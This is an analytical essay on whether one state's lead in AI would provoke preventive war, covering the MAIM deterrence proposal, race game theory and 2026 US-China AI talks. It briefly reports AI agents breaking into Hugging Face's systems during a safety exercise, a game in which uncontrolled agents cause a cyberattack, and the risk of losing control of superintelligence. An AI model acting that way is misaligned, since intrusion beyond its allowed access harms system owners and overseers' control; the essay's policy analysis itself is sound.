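Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can do. By his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The war is an odd example for an argument about peace, because the coalition's superiority did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait without a fight, and he defied the United States again in 2003 despite those losses. A larger lead might make resistance look hopeless even to someone like him, but it would also deepen the weaker side's fear that one concession will lead to another.

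With automated forces, the stronger side would lose less by attacking, so it could attack on weaker evidence of a secret weapons programme. In the earlier example of such an attack, cutting its losses from 10 units to 1 would lower the level of suspicion needed to attack from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

AI might also remove the uncertainty that leads to such attacks. Amodei expects that a powerful enough system could break into almost any computer and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A leading state that could see everything would make fewer of the mistaken attacks that are possible in Debs and Monteiro's model, and a weak state that knew this might not start a programme. Whether wars became more frequent would depend partly on whether AI made fighting cheaper before it made surveillance reliable.

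American drone strikes are the nearest thing to evidence. The United States carried out more than 400 of them in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018 without losing a pilot there. It would hardly have flown so many crewed missions over a nuclear-armed country, which suggests that governments use force more readily when their own people are safe. But in some cases the strikes replaced larger operations, and they killed far fewer people than the ground war in neighboring Afghanistan.

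Soldiers can also restrain governments by refusing orders. Amodei fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he wants courts or legislatures to have some power to switch it off. He is thinking mostly of coups, but the same safeguard would matter for foreign wars. Other restraints would remain, since replacing American soldiers with machines would not, for example, have lowered the price of oil during the war with Iran.

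The largest change might come after an invasion. Monteiro expects nationalism to keep conquest rare, but Amodei imagines a swarm of drones that could follow every citizen around. If this worked, the occupier would avoid the kind of twenty-year insurgency the United States faced in Afghanistan. Its wars would be shorter and less deadly, but it would be much more tempted to start them.

### Attacks on other countries' AI programmes

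Aschenbrenner models his proposal on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. He describes it as ultimately resting on American military power. If a dominant AI power enforced similar limits, weaker states that tried to build advanced AI might face the kind of preventive war that Monteiro predicts.

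The nuclear record suggests that such attacks would be rare but not negligible. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s without being attacked. Israel and the United States attacked only adversaries that could not retaliate effectively, such as Iraq, Syria and eventually Iran. The history also undermines the claim that the regime needs a single dominant power. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the 1968 treaty together, at the height of bipolarity, because neither wanted more nuclear states.

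AI programmes would be easier to stop than nuclear weapons programmes in some ways and harder in others. Amodei considers advanced chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck, so a dominant coalition could often stop a programme by refusing to sell them, which is far easier than bombing. But more governments would refuse to give up advanced AI than nuclear weapons, because they may also lose much of their future economic growth and medical progress. Large data centres are as easy to find and destroy as reactors, but a trained model is a file, so a copy may survive in another country.

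Sabotage may also replace open attack. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. If a dominant power could quietly disable rival programmes this way, fewer of its preventive attacks would count as wars.

### Weighing small wars against a large one

Even if dominance led to frequent small wars, it might save lives overall by making a very large war less likely. The following numbers illustrate this trade-off. The two death tolls are invented, but the rate of small wars, about 0.18 a year, is Monteiro's figure for the United States after 1990.

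Suppose that a dominant AI power fights small wars at that rate and that each kills 200,000 people, which is near the estimate for Afghanistan and far above the toll of the bombing of Serbia. The expected loss is 0.18 × 200,000, or 36,000 lives a year. Suppose also that a war among the leading powers would kill 100 million. Dominance would then prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the yearly chance of the large war by 0.036 percentage points (36,000 / 100 million), which is equivalent to preventing about one such war every 2,800 years.

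| Change to the assumptions | Yearly deaths from small wars caused by dominance | Fall needed in the yearly chance of the large war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 0.036 points |
| Without dominance there would still be 0.10 such wars a year | 16,000 | 0.016 points |
| Automated forces raise the rate to 0.5 a year | 100,000 | 0.1 points |
| Each small war kills 1 million | 180,000 | 0.18 points |
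| The large war kills 1 billion | 36,000 | 0.0036 points |

The large war accounts for most of the deaths in every row. On these assumptions, dominance saves lives if it makes a world war even slightly less likely, and Monteiro's claims about small wars are unlikely to change that conclusion.

But the sum counts all deaths equally, regardless of who dies. Most of the 36,000 would be citizens of weak states, who would have no vote in the dominant country. People in weak states would also gain from avoiding a world war, but probably less than people in the countries that would fight it. An Afghan could therefore reasonably reject a bargain that an American or a Chinese citizen would accept. The sum also leaves out the harm if the dominant power turns tyrannical, and the danger of war while one state is still trying to become dominant.

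There is also no way to check that the fall in risk is real. If the yearly chance of the large war were 0.5 per cent, the chance of a century without one would be about 61 per cent. If dominance lowered the yearly chance by 0.036 percentage points, that figure would rise to about 63 per cent. After a century without the large war, people would have almost no evidence that the small wars had helped prevent it.

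## The risk of war while one state pulls ahead in AI

The wars since 1990 are a poor guide to the risk of war while a state is still trying to become dominant. The United States became the only great power because the Soviet Union collapsed, and no other government could have prevented that collapse by attacking the United States. A state that wanted to dominate through AI would have to build its lead in view of nuclear-armed rivals, who might think they could still stop it.

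The atomic bomb is a closer precedent. The United States built it in secret during the Second World War, but Soviet spies stole important parts of the design. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union responded by copying the bomb rather than going to war.

### When a rival would have reason to attack

The larger a coming shift in power, the more reason a declining state has to fight a preventive war. How much power a state would gain from AI depends largely on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Fearon discusses this in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligent AI would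 struggle to overcome. If he is right, a nuclear state that fell behind in AI would lose influence and income but keep its independence, so it would have little reason to risk nuclear war. But Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

A declining state also has less reason to fight if the shift is slower. In the earlier example, a state whose chance of winning a war was about to fall from 50 to 10 per cent would fight if its discount factor was above 0.6. If the same fall came in four equal steps, the rising state could more easily compensate the declining one at each step. The declining state would then fight only if its discount factor was above about 0.86 at the first step and 0.9 at the last. If each period is a year, a government with a discount factor of 0.8 would go to war over a lead that opened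 in one year, but not over the same lead spread across four.

Rivals also have to see the shift coming, which is harder with AI than with a fleet. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger and both expect to win. Secret cyberattacks could make this worse, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that the enemy had already broken into its systems.

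Finally, the attack has to work. Because a trained model can be copied, an attacker would need to strike while the system was still in training, before anyone knew how powerful it would be. In the invented figures below, the weaker state would lose 100 units if its rival became dominant, and any attack might start a war that was just as bad.

| Action | Chance that the rival would become dominant | Chance that the action stops it | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss from escalation |
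|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike on a few large data centres | 50% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| The same strike, by a government that doubts AI's power | 20% | 60% | 12 | 20 |
| The same strike, on a project spread over many sites | 50% | 30% | 15 | 20 |
| Covert sabotage | 50% | 30% | 15 | 5 |

An air strike makes sense only in the first case. Covert sabotage makes sense even though it is half as likely to work, because it is much less likely to start a war. Sabotage would still be slightly worthwhile if the rival had only a 20 per cent chance of becoming dominant. On these figures, a government would have reason to sabotage a project before it was worried enough to bomb it.

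### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a project to build superintelligence threatens other states because its owner could use the result to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to disable any project that seems likely to succeed. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

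They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from the least to the most severe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling its training or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code or disabling a data centre's power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that serve them |
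| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because spying and sabotage are fairly easy. A state could bury its data centres, but construction might take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

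Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve this standoff deliberately, as the superpowers did in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defences. Under their plan, which they call the "Multipolar Strategy", each side would make clear what it would attack and how, build its data centres far from cities and allow inspections. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American project to win a monopoly because China would not simply wait for the result. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope that the threat of sabotage will give states a reason to accept inspections.

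The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas AI usually improves through many training runs, and governments would have to agree on which one justified sabotage. Sabotage also deters a rival only if the rival expects it, but Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend methods that leave few traces. A training run that failed because of an ordinary fault could then look like an attack.

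Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote the paper with Rendall, raised a different problem in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to guard their models better against terrorists, but the same defences could make a missile strike more tempting to a rival government.

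Beijing may also find it hard to know whom to threaten. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments for and against each premise of this kind of deterrence, notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, though it says Washington would probably take more control if China began attacking their projects. The paper's first premise is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If Chinese leaders do not believe this, they have little reason to risk sabotage.

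*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the MAIM proposal compelling but objects to great powers threatening to attack one another to enforce limits on AI. It proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a promise of restraint not backed by a threat is worthless, since each side would fear that the other was continuing its AI work in secret.

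### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also expect a bid for AI dominance to provoke attacks, but they conclude that states should agree not to make one. They adopt two assumptions from people who want the United States to win the race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, China and Russia would regard an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack it with computer viruses, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that the war would stay limited. The paper does not predict whether superintelligence will arrive or how powerful it will be.

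Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race its rivals in AI without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. They might not know how close the American project was to success, but its power use, construction sites, chip supplies and staff would probably reveal this. Or they might hold back from war because they thought they could still win the race, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

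Aschenbrenner's proposal of a two-year American lead has a serious problem. The larger the lead, the less hope China has of winning the race and the more reason it has to attack.

Theft creates a similar difficulty. The United States cannot keep its lead if China can steal American models, but preventing theft may lead China to turn to force.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, so each state needs very little trust in the other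 to prefer restraint.

The result depends on the low value Katzke and Futerman give to racing alone, which they choose because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. If that value were 9, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival at least as likely to hold back as to race. If it were more than 10, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, making the game a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who trusts the winner to control its AI would choose a high value.

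Other modellers disagree about which game fits. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The mathematics is simple in both cases, and the dispute is over how much a government would value winning alone.

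### RAND's studies and simulation games

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, addresses the danger of preventive war most directly. They developed a framework of the conditions that encourage or discourage preventive attacks and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can at least match people. They considered attacks by states that want to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves and by states that want to deny them to a rival.

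*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* is a later revision of the paper. In his newsletter, Import AI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that, according to the paper, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He saw a dilemma in this, because telling officials how much AI might change the world could make them more willing to attack, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared.

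The risk depends on what leaders believe, so a government could attack a project that would have failed, or ignore one that would succeed. Public arguments for dominance may also add to the danger. Katzke and Futerman note that when Dario Amodei writes of military superiority and an "eternal 1991", he gives Beijing and Moscow a clear reason to worry.

The closest thing to experimental evidence comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players represent governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described what they saw while running 43 games over four years. Katzke and Futerman report that the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, because they feared for their survival without a treaty to protect their independence.

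This shows that people who accept the premise can easily reason their way to an attack. It is much weaker evidence of how often real governments would do so. The organisers told players that AI would transform the world, whereas a real president would hear conflicting advice about that. Players also lose nothing if a simulated nuclear war breaks out.

In a RAND exercise, participants advised an American president during a cyberattack. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The exercise was about managing a crisis rather than preventive attack, but it shows how a government might have to respond before it knew whether another state was responsible.

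Some RAND researchers would rather prepare for such shocks than try to win the AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent it.

### Reasons to expect no attack

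Governments have often let a rival grow stronger when they could have tried to stop it. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but decided against it.

This is compatible with Taylor's claim about the preventive origins of great-power wars. Shifts in power are common and such wars are rare, so any one shift may be unlikely to lead to war even if most of the great wars began with a shift.

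A lagging state may be more cautious than the history of nuclear programmes suggests. In most cases, a stronger country was deciding whether to attack a weaker one. In today's AI race, China would have the clearest motive to attack, and its target would be a stronger nuclear power. But if the United States feared losing its lead, it would also have a motive to attack, and more freedom to do so.

A gradual lead might never provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a lead would bring dominance, because rivals would see where the race was going and intervene early, and because the technology would spread. The argument about spread is stronger than the one about early intervention, because a government that sees a rival gain slowly can hope to catch up and loses little by waiting in any given year. Britain waited in this way while the United States overtook it.

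A secret lead would not provoke anyone until rivals suspected it. A suspected lead could be more dangerous than a visible one, because rivals would have to guess its size and might attack a project that was less advanced than they feared. Some analysts therefore worry less about the race itself than about the ambiguous years before anyone has AGI. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection by Perry World House and RAND, argues that faster development could even improve stability.

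### How far ahead the United States is

Nobody has a reliable figure for the gap between American and Chinese AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many leading open models are Chinese, but this estimate does not measure the gap between the two countries, because American companies also release open models and Chinese companies may keep some of their best work private.

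Estimates of China's position in AI vary with what people measure. By some tests its models are about as good as American ones, but it has far less computing power. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in its effort to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had an interest in showing that American export controls were working.

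Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States had an advantage in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that China currently has little reason to attack, because it can still hope to win the race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

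American policy may be weakening that restraint. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent abroad. If the controls work, they will widen the lead that Aschenbrenner wants but also make China less hopeful of catching up. President Trump seems aware of one limit to this policy, since KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying that if American companies do not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

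### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the next round would be in November.

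If the United States and China had a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, it could prevent a war that starts because one of them mistakes an accident for an attack. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Beijing might think it was under attack. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident had to be before they told each other.

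After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This addresses a danger raised by Rendall and colleagues, who fear that a weaker state losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. But neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

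None of these agreements limits how far either country may pull ahead in AI, and such a lead could give the other a motive for preventive war. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A limit on the lead would require each side to inspect the other's data centres, and so far they have not agreed even on what counts as an incident.

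Little progress has been visible since then. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue would be held on 27 November. But on 3 December Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. At a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese AI experts had rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development, though they supported cooperation on safety. One of them, Gong Ke, urged the two governments to put the channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.
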